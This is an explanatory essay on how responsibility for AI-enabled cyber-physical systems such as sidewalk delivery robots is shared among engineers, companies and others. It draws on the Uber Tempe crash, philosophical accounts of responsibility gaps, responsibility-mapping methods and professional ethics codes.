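# The responsibilities of software engineers for AI-enabled cyber-physical systems, from design to operation

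## What AI-enabled cyber-physical systems are and what their engineers do

A cyber-physical system uses software to sense and act on the physical world. Examples include cars, drones, care robots and power-grid controllers. Many newer ones contain machine-learning components, whose behaviour engineers fit to data rather than write as explicit rules. Many also stay connected to a network while in use. *Digital Sovereignty and Software Engineering for the IoT-laden, AI/ML-driven Era* (Berger, 2022) describes such a device as a set of sensors, possibly with actuators such as motors or brakes, that works in a particular environment and has continuous access to powerful computers in the cloud.

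The engineers who build and run these systems carry different responsibilities from other programmers, mainly because their software's errors can do physical harm. A team that ships a broken web page can restore yesterday's version, but physical systems generally have no exact and easy reset, as the Shanghai AI Laboratory points out in *Physical AI* (2026), and restoring the software does not undo an injury. Timing also matters, because a correct estimate of a pedestrian's position is useless if it comes too late to brake. An engineer's fair share of responsibility therefore depends on how the device works and who else is involved.

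The sidewalk delivery robot, a wheeled box that carries food from a shop to a customer, is a good example to learn from because it is simpler than a robotaxi and no longer a novelty. In *Autonomous delivery moves into the mainstream* (2026), Starship Technologies reported more than 3,000 robots, 10 million deliveries and over 125,000 road crossings a day. The example robot used here has cameras, a learned pedestrian detector, motor control, a cloud back end and a remote help desk.

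### From camera to wheel

*A Unified AI, Embedded, Simulation, and Mechanical Design Approach* (Gamar, Abduljalil and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype robot from Mansoura University in Egypt. The robot weighs 15 kg and drives at up to 3 metres per second. Its perception and planning software runs on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap general-purpose computer, and a small microcontroller runs the motors.

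Suppose a woman steps out of a doorway a few metres ahead. The camera delivers an image as an array of pixel values. The detector turns that array into a list of boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian", a probability and an estimated position. Other software combines the boxes with readings from a lidar (a laser rangefinder) and from motion sensors. One planner has already picked the route. A second, faster planner predicts where the woman will walk and chooses a new speed and direction, which the Raspberry Pi sends to the microcontroller as a short command over a serial cable. The microcontroller compares the commanded wheel speed with the measured speed and corrects the motor power according to the size of the error, its accumulated past and its rate of change, a method called PID (proportional, integral and derivative) control. The wheels slow, and the cycle repeats with the next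 image.

The microcontroller also cuts the motor power to zero if no valid command arrives for 200 milliseconds. At top speed the robot travels 60 centimetres in that time, and then further as it rolls to a stop. This safety rule protects against a crashed computer or a loose cable, but not against a detector that misses the woman, because the commands then keep arriving on schedule but are wrong. Gamar and colleagues evaluated their prototype qualitatively, so their paper shows how the parts fit together but not how safe the result is.

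Commercial robots add more safeguards to the same basic design. In its annual report for 2025 (*Form 10-K*), Serve Robotics, a US company with over 2,000 sidewalk robots, lists a mechanical brake that stops the robot when power or computing fails, and emergency braking that overrides a remote supervisor's commands when they risk a collision. Its robots carry lidar and ultrasonic sensors as well as cameras, so one sensor may detect an object that another misses.

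Serve's remote supervisors watch the fleet by video over the mobile network and step in at some crossings or when a robot gets stuck. One supervisor can oversee several deliveries at once. Strictly speaking, remote assistance means that a distant human gives information or advice to a machine that still controls itself, whereas in remote driving the human controls the machine. *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets* (Jones, 2026) reports that Coco Robotics, a competitor, relied on remote driving until it launched a self-driving model in February 2026.

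### Written rules and learned behaviour

The 200-millisecond rule fits in a sentence, and an engineer can find it in the source code, compare it with the requirement, then pull out the cable and time the stop. Nobody can check the pedestrian detector this way, because nobody has written down what a pedestrian looks like in pixel values. *How neural networks help delivery robots navigate* (Pärnamaa, 2018), an engineer's account of Starship's early detector, explains how the team builds one instead. They start with a program made of random numbers, show it labelled examples, and let an optimisation algorithm adjust the numbers until the predicted boxes fit better.

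The examples therefore serve as a specification. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, concludes that this specification will always be incomplete, because no one can collect data for every possible combination of inputs. For inputs that fall between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that the model will interpolate sensibly. The examples themselves also require judgement, and whoever exercises it is writing part of the specification, whatever their job title. Pärnamaa's team, for instance, had to decide whether the detector should report a car reflected in a window, what it should do with a person on a poster, and whether a trailer full of cars counts as one object or several.

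Conventional software also has many bugs and gaps in its specification, but an engineer who finds a faulty rule can usually locate the line and correct it. Because a learned fault has no single line to correct, engineers usually try to correct it by retraining the model on different data, which may change its behaviour in other situations.

The errors are also statistical. Training tends to favour common cases over rare ones, and a model can rely on the wrong clue. The National Academies committee cites a system that used snow in the background to tell bears from dogs. No amount of care brings the error rate to zero, so it matters how often errors occur and how the rest of the robot handles them. Even rare errors add up across a large fleet. If a dangerous mistake happened once in a million road crossings (an invented rate, for illustration), a fleet making 125,000 crossings a day would produce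 one about every eight days.

Any such rate is specific to the place and time in which it was measured. Gamar and colleagues trained their detector on KITTI, a public collection of driving scenes recorded from a car, and then mounted it on a sidewalk robot 32 centimetres tall. A detector's score on images taken from a car is weak evidence of how well it will work on images taken from a small robot. Engineers therefore state an operational design domain, the conditions (places, weather, speeds, users) for which they designed the system. They look for hazards within that domain, conditions that could lead to harm, such as a robot rolling into a crossing as a cyclist approaches. They then assemble a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

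### From a recording to an update

Conditions inside the operational design domain also change. Pärnamaa gives the example of electric scooters that suddenly appear on sidewalks. A detector whose training data contained no scooters will classify them unreliably, its output will conflict with data from the other sensors, and the robot will request help from a human operator.

Engineers also use data from that moment to improve the detector. In the Egyptian prototype, the robot uploads camera snapshots to the cloud with the detector's boxes or a note of the failure. People label the scooters, then engineers retrain the detector on cloud computers and test it on recordings they kept out of the training set. They send the new version to the fleet over a network, which is called an over-the-air update. The National Academies committee calls this process the "outer loop" and treats it as a requirement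 for any system that works among things its designers could not list in advance.

Testing a new model is hard because other components depend on its output. In Starship's robot, Pärnamaa wrote, dozens of other components used the detector's output, and each had settings tuned to the old version. A new detector might be better on average but worse at detecting large cars, or it might report higher probabilities for everything, so that the other components' thresholds no longer fit. For that reason, his team checked each new version on separate groups of images.

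Companies now want to train their systems on much more data. In *Scaling Physical AI for Sidewalk Autonomy*, Zhou (2025) describes the strategy at Coco, where he is chief AI scientist. The company aims to train a general navigation model on video from its whole fleet, refine it by trial and error in simulated streets, and train it further on each intervention by a remote operator, such as steering a robot round a building site. Much of this was still a plan when he wrote.

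This is why development and operation are no longer clearly separate. They were never entirely separate, since safety engineers have long counted monitoring and maintenance among their tasks, but that work is meant to keep a system meeting its original requirements. The outer loop uses data from the daily operation of devices already in public use to change what they can recognise and how they behave, so much of the engineering work comes after launch.

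### The engineer's job

Berger's 2022 position paper on digital sovereignty (the long-term ability to make one's own decisions about a system) lists what employers expect of a "full-stack" engineer for connected devices. The term comes from job advertisements and means someone who can work on every layer of the product. For the delivery robot, that person would design, train and validate the pedestrian detector. They would build the cloud services that take orders and track the fleet, and write the embedded software that runs on the robot, often with little memory and a patchy connection. They would also maintain the automated pipelines that test and package every code change, and similar pipelines that measure how changes in the training data affect the detector.

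The last item on the list is experiments on fleets. Engineers split the robots into groups, give one group the new software and compare the results. Web companies routinely test page layouts this way, but an experiment on a sidewalk also involves passers-by who never signed up for the service.

Few people could do all of this work well, and companies divide it among many employees. Serve had 380 employees at the end of 2025, about 38% of them in engineering or product roles and 49% in operations. The typical engineer therefore knows one layer in detail and largely has to trust that the others work.

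The largest change since 2022 is in who writes the code. Berger discussed GitHub Copilot, which at the time produced fragments of code from a comment in plain English. Engineers now use coding agents, programs that carry out multi-step programming tasks on their own. In the survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), half of the respondents used agents daily and 32% worked on safety-critical systems. The survey included only people who already used agents, so its figures don't show how common agents are across the profession.

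There is less evidence on software closer to the hardware, and it is more mixed. Sun and Staron (2026), in *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering*, interviewed ten senior experts at four companies trying out generative AI for embedded software. Some teams give the agent access to the compiler so it can correct its own errors, and keep their prompts under version control like any other engineering document. The engineer's work shifts towards supervising and validating, and one participant insisted that developers have to rewrite the generated code rather than just take it. The same request can also produce different code on different runs, which conflicts with the industry's aim of tracing every line back to a requirement.

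Fares and Herbold (2026), in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?*, observed four industrial-robot programmers doing six types of task, with and without an AI agent, on two days eight weeks apart. The agent did not make them faster or better, except at highly repetitive code. Results improved by the second day, after the programmers had gained practice and the researchers had reconfigured the agent, and experience with AI mattered more than experience with robots. The sample was tiny. The firm's confidentiality rules also limited the agent to an open-weight model on a local server, so the study does not measure what the strongest agents can do. It suggests that skill at supervising an agent is separate from skill at robotics, and an engineer who is responsible for generated motor code needs both.

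### Who else has a hand in the device

The engineer shares the robot with a good many others.

| Actor | Part in the delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Data supplier | Provides the images and labels from which the detector learns |
| Component maker | Sells parts such as the onboard computer, the lidar or the video link |
| Integrator | Joins parts, models and software into one working system |
| Manufacturer | Answers in law for the product, as distinct from the engineers it employs |
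| Operator | Runs the fleet from day to day, including charging, repair and recovery |
| Remote assistant | Helps a robot from a distance when it cannot proceed alone |
| Regulator | Decides where robots may drive and on what conditions |

One company may fill several of these rows. Serve designs its robots, integrates them and operates the fleet, and it hopes to license its video and lidar recordings to others, which would also make it a data supplier. But contract manufacturers assemble the robots, and Serve depends on Nvidia and the lidar maker Ouster for parts with few or no alternative sources. DriveU.auto supplies the software for the remote connection, according to The Robot Report. Some of these suppliers also serve competitors. Coco and its rival Cartken both build on Nvidia's Jetson computing platform, so a flaw in it could affect several fleets at once.

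States and cities regulate sidewalk robots differently. By Serve's count, more than twenty-five US states and some cities expressly permit them, and most other places allow them by default.

These systems also depend on people whom no engineering plan lists as part of them. *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), a field study, found that shop and restaurant staff loaded the robots, confirmed deliveries in a separate app, and split large orders between machines by calling for backup with an "SOS" button. One worker, alone at the counter, could not keep up. If a cashier in that position leaves a lid open or sends off an overloaded robot, the cause is partly a design that assumed someone would have time to do the work properly.

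## What it means to be responsible, and who is

Suppose the overloaded robot topples at a kerb and breaks a passer-by's toe. A bystander may say that the cashier who sent it off is responsible, a lawyer may name the manufacturer, and an accident investigator may point to the engineer who mounted the cargo box so high. These answers can all be consistent, because "responsible" has several senses.

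The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished these senses in *Punishment and Responsibility*, and Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adapted his scheme to machine learning in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. They put every claim about responsibility into the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". Whoever makes the claim then has to say who A is (a person, an institution or an AI system), what O is (a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence), and which kind of responsibility connects them.

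### Four kinds of responsibility

Causal responsibility means being a cause of something. Porter and colleagues suggest the NESS test, under which something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. An overloaded robot, a high kerb and a foot in the wrong place were together enough to break the toe, and the kerb and the foot would not have been enough without the overload. The overload is therefore a cause, but so is the kerb, and the test does not rank them.

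Role responsibility covers the tasks and obligations that come with a role. Some are tasks an employer assigns, such as answering alarms on the night shift. Others are moral or legal duties, such as the duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to cause foreseeable harm. Porter and colleagues give four criteria for a good role: it should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not conflict with the person's other duties. A role fails the last criterion if, for example, a manager requires an engineer to deliver by Friday whatever the tests show.

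Legal liability means being subject to a legal sanction, either punishment or an order to pay compensation.

Moral responsibility comes in two degrees. An outcome is *attributable* to someone who helped cause it, could practically have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen it. Other people may fairly ask that person for their reasons. The person is also *accountable*, and deserves blame, only if they fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally owe one another. Someone with good reasons still has to give them, but does not deserve blame.

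These kinds of responsibility often go together, but a person can have one without the others, as two invented cases show. A shop worker loads a robot properly and sends it off, but an axle with a hidden crack breaks on the way and the robot falls on someone. She is a cause of the injury, but inspecting axles was not her job and she has done nothing to deserve blame or a lawsuit. An engineer on call is responsible for answering alarms even on a night when none sounds and no harm occurs.

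A company can also be liable when it did nothing wrong. Under vicarious liability, an employer may have to pay if a technician carelessly damages a parked car while at work. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) note in *What's my role?* that the employer need not have been a cause of the damage at all. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 framework, which treats causation as necessary for liability, so the framework is better read as a guide to the usual case.

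On this account, moral responsibility requires causation, but not an assigned role or liability. For example, an engineer from another team might switch off a robot's warning buzzer because the noise annoys him. If a blind pedestrian then walks into the robot and is frightened but not injured, the engineer deserves blame, even though he was not assigned to work on the robot and the pedestrian has little to sue over.

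Role responsibility mainly concerns what someone must do in the future, while liability and blame concern who answers for what has already happened. Causation is relevant to both, since investigators trace causes after an accident and safety engineers trace possible causes beforehand. People who confuse looking for causes with looking for culprits may stop looking for causes. NHS England, which runs England's public health service, advises investigators of patient-safety incidents not to use the word "cause" because readers associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is easy to overstate, since being a cause is only one of the conditions for blame.

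### The argument for a responsibility gap

An AI system can be a cause, and engineers can give it tasks. But Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot be liable, because no legal system treats it as a person, or blameworthy, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. The philosopher Vera Hoffmann-Kolss gives a slightly different reason in *Who is responsible when an AI drone crashes?* (2026), an interview in the University of Bern's online magazine, Uniaktuell. She says a responsible machine would have to be aware of the good and bad consequences of its actions and make independent decisions, and she does not believe that current systems meet these conditions. Sebastiano Panichella, who tests the safety of drones and robots at the same university, is less sure about chatbots, because one could argue that they act independently. For drones and robots, he assigns responsibility to users who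 misuse them and manufacturers who design them badly.

If the machine is not to blame, perhaps nobody is. The philosopher Andreas Matthias drew this conclusion about machines that learn in a 2004 article, *The responsibility gap*. With its unstated step filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they had control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
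2. The makers of a learning system neither control nor foresee what it will do in new situations.
3. Nobody else controls or foresees it either.
4. So when the system's learned behaviour causes harm, nobody deserves blame.

Most people accept something like premise 1, since they do not blame a driver for a tyre that bursts without warning. The wording matters, though, because Porter and colleagues ask whether a person could *reasonably* have foreseen the consequences, not whether they actually did. Not knowing how badly a pedestrian detector works at night therefore does not excuse an engineer who never tested it at night.

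Premise 2 is true of particular errors but usually false of kinds of error. Nobody at a robot company can predict that the detector will miss a particular woman in a particular doorway on Tuesday, but every competent engineer there knows that it will miss somebody at some point. Similarly, the makers do not control the robot's steering once it is moving, but they have already chosen its top speed, its sensors, its emergency brake and the streets where it drives.

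They also chose to put it on the street. The usual reply to Matthias is that deploying even an unpredictable machine is a voluntary act whose risks its makers can foresee. Porter and colleagues come close to this reply in an invented case about a crewless cargo ship. The ship loses its connection to a remote operator in heavy rain. Its cameras are caked in salt, its learned collision-avoidance system fails to recognise a crewed ship ahead, and several sailors die. The operator could not have steered without a connection, so the failure to steer is not attributable to the operator, who might still have warned the other crew. The owner could have had the cameras cleaned, which also counts against premise 3. The manufacturer could have decided not to approve the system, but Porter and colleagues leave open whether it could have foreseen that the system's inevitable failures to classify some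 obstacles were serious enough to kill.

The reply is good, but it shows only that somebody must always answer for deploying the machine, not that every victim has somebody to blame. Accidents with ordinary machines don't always leave somebody to blame either. Every car maker knows that some of its cars will be involved in deaths, and few people think that each death is the maker's fault. Suppose a robot company tested its machine thoroughly, kept it to conditions that it handles well, and had strong evidence that it was safer than the vans it replaced. A death would still be attributable to the company, which would owe the family and the public an explanation, but the company would not deserve blame if the explanation held up.

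The reply also changes how responsibility is divided within the company. The engineer who trained the detector rarely decides when to launch, and the executives who do decide rely on what engineers tell them about its errors. Her share of the responsibility therefore depends more on whether she measured the error rates honestly and reported the bad results than on whether she could have predicted a particular error.

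The philosophers Lauritz Munch, Jakob Mainz and Jens Christian Bjerring argued in 2023 that a few responsibility gaps would be welcome. As Ryan and colleagues summarise the argument, a gap can spare individuals unfair blame, and giving a decision to a machine can relieve people of the burden of making it. Ryan and colleagues themselves reject leaving gaps unexamined. They want people to stay out of positions where they would be blamed unfairly, and they want organisations to learn from accidents, but they don't want more punishment. The two views are easier to combine than they seem, because the first is mostly about blame after an event and the second is about duties before it. For example, a company could accept that nobody deserves blame for a rare misclassification and still assign a named person to look for misclassifications.

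### Many hands and the nearest human

Even when several people deserve some blame, outsiders may be unable to tell who they are. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to what a large organisation does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for the result. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996). In such cases several people may each partly meet the conditions for blame, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody meets them. A data supplier, a lidar maker and a fleet operator, for example, can each blame the others.

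Thompson later used the banking crisis of 2007 and the Gulf of Mexico oil spill of 2010 as examples, and noted that blame can unfairly miss some people and fall on others. He proposed setting up separate bodies with a duty of oversight, and giving conflicting responsibilities to different parties. At a robot company, the second proposal might mean that the manager responsible for the launch date does not also sign off the safety tests.

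The problem of many hands also affects whom victims sue. In the crewless ship case, Porter and colleagues expect that a claimant's lawyers might bring a claim against whoever made or maintained the cameras. Proving that someone neglected a lens is much easier than tracing a neural network's failure to a person or company.

The person closest to the machine is often the easiest to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish named this the "moral crumple zone", because the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure of the wider system much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Tom Lawton and colleagues use "liability sink" for the legal counterpart, in which that person also faces the lawsuits. Their example is a doctor who follows an AI system's wrong recommendation. Designers and hospital managers made most of the relevant decisions long before, but the doctor was the final check,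 and the patient knows the doctor's name. A remote assistant for a fleet of robots could easily end up in the same position.

The nearest human may still have done something wrong. Porter and colleagues suggest asking whether that person could practically have acted differently, whether they understood the situation well enough, and whether they were expected to do too much in their role. The answers are often a matter of degree.

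### The collision in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system, was driving itself at about 44 mph (71 km/h). A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

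The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the collision. Its job is to find causes, not to assign blame, and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct how the software classified Herzberg and predicted her path.

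| Seconds before impact | Classification | Software's prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
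| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, an emergency, but the software holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path, so an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time, and the system tracked her until the crash, but it did not recognize that she was crossing the road. Whenever her classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object even though she was walking steadily across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and vehicles and bicycles in a lane as probably following the lane. For a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, it could predict a crossing only from observed movement, and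 only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then did nothing for a second. Uber had designed this delay, called "action suppression", for situations that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a more abrupt change in braking than the software allowed. The company was worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the safety driver time to take over, but no alert told her that it had begun. After the delay, the software was allowed to brake hard only if that would still prevent the collision. It was too late for that, so the car did not brake hard even to soften the impact. It hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h).

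The Volvo had its own factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving. The companies said that the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and that the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with its own system active, varying how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the situation on a track with a dummy and found that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which commands would take priority. The systems were working together by December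 2018, so the engineering problem was solvable within months.

The safety driver's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads, including five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and react in time to prevent it.

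Her employer had made such inattention more likely. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the crew in each car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The Tempe group had no separate safety division, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture, meaning the company's shared values and habits in handling risk. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as contributing factors.

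The responsibility gap explains little of this. Nobody could have predicted the exact sequence of classifications, but people chose to discard the tracking history, delay the brakes, switch off Volvo's system and remove the second crew member. Uber trained its safety drivers to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered them. In less than a year before the crash, the company had also caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule. Uber could therefore have foreseen the danger and acted differently, and it fell short of ordinary safety practice. By the criteria of Porter and colleagues, that makes a strong case for moral accountability.

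The courts never tested that case. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family without admitting liability. Only the safety driver faced charges. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and avoided prison. The engineers' names are not in the public record, but that does not settle whether they could have committed a crime. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (Singh and Singh, 2025) describes one model under which programmers are accessories if the crime was a foreseeable result of their work.

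Porter and colleagues treat the case as a real-world liability sink, while agreeing that the driver was negligent. Both points seem right. The NTSB cites consistent research findings that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Watching a mostly reliable car for hours is therefore hard for anyone to do well. But the driver chose to watch television, which is different from losing concentration, and she could have left the phone in her bag. She deserved some of the blame, but it was unfair that nobody else had to answer for the rest in court.

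### Mapping responsibilities in advance

Ryan and colleagues developed a method for finding such problems before an accident. Experts on a system draw a diagram of who is responsible for what during development and operation. People, institutions and AI systems each have their own symbol. Rectangles represent tasks and events, and a document symbol represents resources, such as a training dataset or a collision warning. Labelled arrows show relationships, for example that an engineer has a task, that a driver uses a warning, or that a company is subordinate to a regulator.

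The experts then go through the diagram with a list of guidewords. Chemical engineers have long done something similar in hazard and operability studies, applying phrases such as "too much" to each part of a plant and asking what would happen. Ryan and colleagues use seven guidewords for responsibilities. The invented examples below apply them to the delivery robot.

| Guideword | Possible problem |
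|---|---|
| Insufficient or partial | A tester checks the pedestrian detector only in daylight |
| Misassigned | A cashier has to judge whether the brakes are worn |
| Overloaded | One worker serves customers and loads four robots at once |
| Duplicated or conflicting | The manufacturer and the fleet operator both change the speed limits |
| Missing | Nobody reviews near misses |
| Early, late or out of order | Retraining begins before anyone has checked the new labels |
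| Incorrect | A technician calibrates the lidar with the wrong settings |

An earlier list by Gordon Baxter and Ian Sommerville also included "not communicated", which Ryan and colleagues do not list separately among their seven. For example, engineers may know that a detector works badly on scooters, and remote assistants may have the job of dealing with scooters, but the arrangement fails if nobody tells the assistants about the weakness.

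Ryan and colleagues first applied the method to the Tempe crash. One diagram shows the tasks before the crash, and another adds guidewords and responsibilities from the accident report. For example, it labels the collision warning "late" and Uber's risk analysis "insufficient". The result adds no new facts about the crash, but it makes it easy to see that poor risk analysis led to a system that warned the driver late. Safety therefore depended more heavily on her attention, which the company was barely checking.

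They hold Uber morally responsible for its poor safety culture, but mark its poor risk analysis as only a causal contribution, because staff worked under great pressure to deliver and felt unable to raise concerns. The second judgement is open to question. Those conditions might excuse individual employees, but they are a weak excuse for the company, which is the actor in the diagram, because much of the pressure came from inside it.

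In the other example, Ryan and colleagues looked ahead to what could go wrong with a tool they were developing. The tool predicts whether a patient with type 2 diabetes has a high or low risk of complications, such as a heart attack, in the next six months, and a doctor uses it as a second opinion. Using the guidewords, they found that nobody had the task of checking the tool's third-party software, where an unnoticed bug could affect the predictions. The training data had come from many unknown clinic staff over many years, and gaps in the data could lead to wrong treatment for patients from poorly represented groups. The team gave the developer extra tasks, such as assessing the quality of the data.

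Several other remedies relied on the doctor to discuss the prediction with the patient, study the tool's explanations and put clinical expertise first. Ryan and colleagues recognised that this could overload the doctor, lengthen appointments and create another liability sink. Anyone using the method should therefore go through the guidewords again after adding remedies.

Two examples are weak evidence that the method prevents accidents. For Tempe, the analysts already knew what had gone wrong, and the diabetes tool was their own project. They point out that the best test would be whether a diagram had anticipated a real accident, which nobody can ethically arrange. They also have no firm criteria yet for deciding who is morally accountable, so two teams might label the same arrow differently. A diagram can only be as detailed as the information behind it, and the Tempe diagrams show Uber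 as a single actor, without separate engineers or managers. Herzberg does not appear because the method starts from people with tasks, and she had none. Ryan and colleagues intend to find a way to include bystanders. A delivery robot's diagram would need to include them, since the people most at risk are passers-by on the pavement.

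## Professional duties and code written by AI

Professional codes exist largely to protect people like Elaine Herzberg, who have no contract with the engineers and no say in the design. Two codes matter most for software. The first is the Software Engineering Code, which dates from 1999 and appears online as the IEEE Computer Society's *Code of Ethics*. A joint task force of that society and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional societies in computing, wrote it. The second, ACM (2018), covers everyone who works in computing.

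| Duty | Software Engineering Code (1999) | ACM Code (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Public safety | Public health, safety and welfare come before the interests of employer and client | The public good is always the main consideration |
| Competence | Work within one's competence and be honest about gaps in it | Tell the employer or client on discovering a lack of expertise |
| Approval | Approve software only with a well-founded belief that it is safe, meets its specifications and passes appropriate tests | No separate rule on approval, but engineers must evaluate systems thoroughly and take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning |
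| Dangers | Disclose actual or potential dangers to appropriate people or authorities | Report any sign of a risk that might result in harm |
| Going outside | Report serious violations of the code to authorities if talking to those involved is impossible, counterproductive or dangerous | Blowing the whistle may be necessary if leaders do not act |

The approval rule is the most demanding. Hearing no complaints about a new pedestrian detector does not give an engineer a well-founded belief that it is safe. The rule also lists safety and tests separately, so a passed test is not enough if the engineer has other reasons to think the robot is dangerous.

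When nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the ACM code also requires engineers to reassess the risks frequently as the system evolves in use, or else not to deploy it. A delivery robot whose makers keep retraining it on fleet data is a good example of such a system.

Neither code mentions coding agents. The IEEE Computer Society still published the 1999 wording in 2026, and ACM's current code dates from 2018. By contrast, the Institution of Civil Engineers, a British professional body, overhauled its code of conduct in April 2026, partly because of the rise of AI (ICE, 2026). Still, the older wording is general enough to cover most new cases. For example, the 1999 duty to ensure adequate testing and review applies to any software an engineer works on, and an engineer who instructs an agent and accepts its code is plainly working on that software.

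### Sanctions and licences

The 1999 code sets out obligations for anyone who claims or hopes to be a software engineer, but it contains no penalties. ACM enforces its own code only against its members and members of its special interest groups. Under ACM's enforcement procedures, sanctions range from a letter of admonishment, through conference bans, publication bans and suspension, to expulsion. If a case reaches the ACM Council, a sanction requires the votes of three quarters of all Council members. The member then has 30 days to appeal to the Appeals Committee.

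These procedures are poorly suited to defects in machines. A complainant normally has 180 days from the alleged violation to file, but a fault in a robot's braking code could easily stay hidden for longer. ACM may also decline or defer a complaint about a matter that a court or government is already investigating, and such an investigation is likely after a death. A member whom ACM expels can also keep working in the same job. The codes may still matter in court, where judges can use professional standards as evidence of what a careful engineer would do.

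Licensed engineers have more to lose, because a licensing body can revoke their licences if they break its code of conduct. In most of Canada, people cannot legally call themselves engineers without a licence. Texas licensed its first software engineer in 1998, but had issued only 44 such licences by May 2002.

ACM and IEEE, the two societies behind the 1999 code, disagreed about licensing software engineers. ACM left a joint committee on the software profession in May 1999 because the committee supported the Texas licensing scheme. ACM argued that knowledge of how to build software was too immature for licensing, and that even if it were mature, a licence would give the public false assurance. IEEE continued to support making software a branch of traditional engineering. A US licensing exam for software engineers began in 2013, but the organisers dropped it in 2019 because too few people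 took it.

Critics also objected that the licensing exams covered physics and calculus, which most programmers never use. This objection is weaker for cyber-physical systems, since somebody on the team has to calculate how far a robot rolls after its motors cut out. The worry that licensing gives false assurance is more serious, because passing an exam is weak evidence that an engineer can judge a detector's training data decades later. However, licensed engineers could refuse a manager's request on the grounds that they would lose their licence, which even an impatient manager would understand. Licensing would still not cover many of the relevant engineers in the United States, where most states exempt those who design products for the manufacturer that employs them.

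### Do codes change what engineers do?

A code without sanctions could still work if engineers let it guide their decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined starting as lead developer at a fictional company. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The rest read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version and could open the full text. Participants then chose one of two actions or "unsure" for each of 11 written scenarios.

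The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. McNamara and colleagues also tracked whether the students had looked at the code of ethics, and excluding the two who had barely looked at it did not change the results.

This result does not quite show that codes are useless. In the scenario on the responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the same action, compared with 59% of those who did not see it. Among students, the figures were 79% and 68%. In groups this small, these gaps could easily be due to chance, but they could also reflect a modest real effect. The control group had also just read about strong ethical standards, which may have narrowed the difference. The study measured what people said they would do, which may differ from what they do when a manager is waiting.

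A news story seemed to matter more. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected official tests and cut the car's pollution during them. None of the nineteen students who mentioned the scandal afterwards had agreed to write such software, while the other students were more willing. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal, and the published counts imply that 42 of them would have written the software, 21 in each group. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that an engineering course might do better to teach the Tempe crash than to hand out a list of principles.

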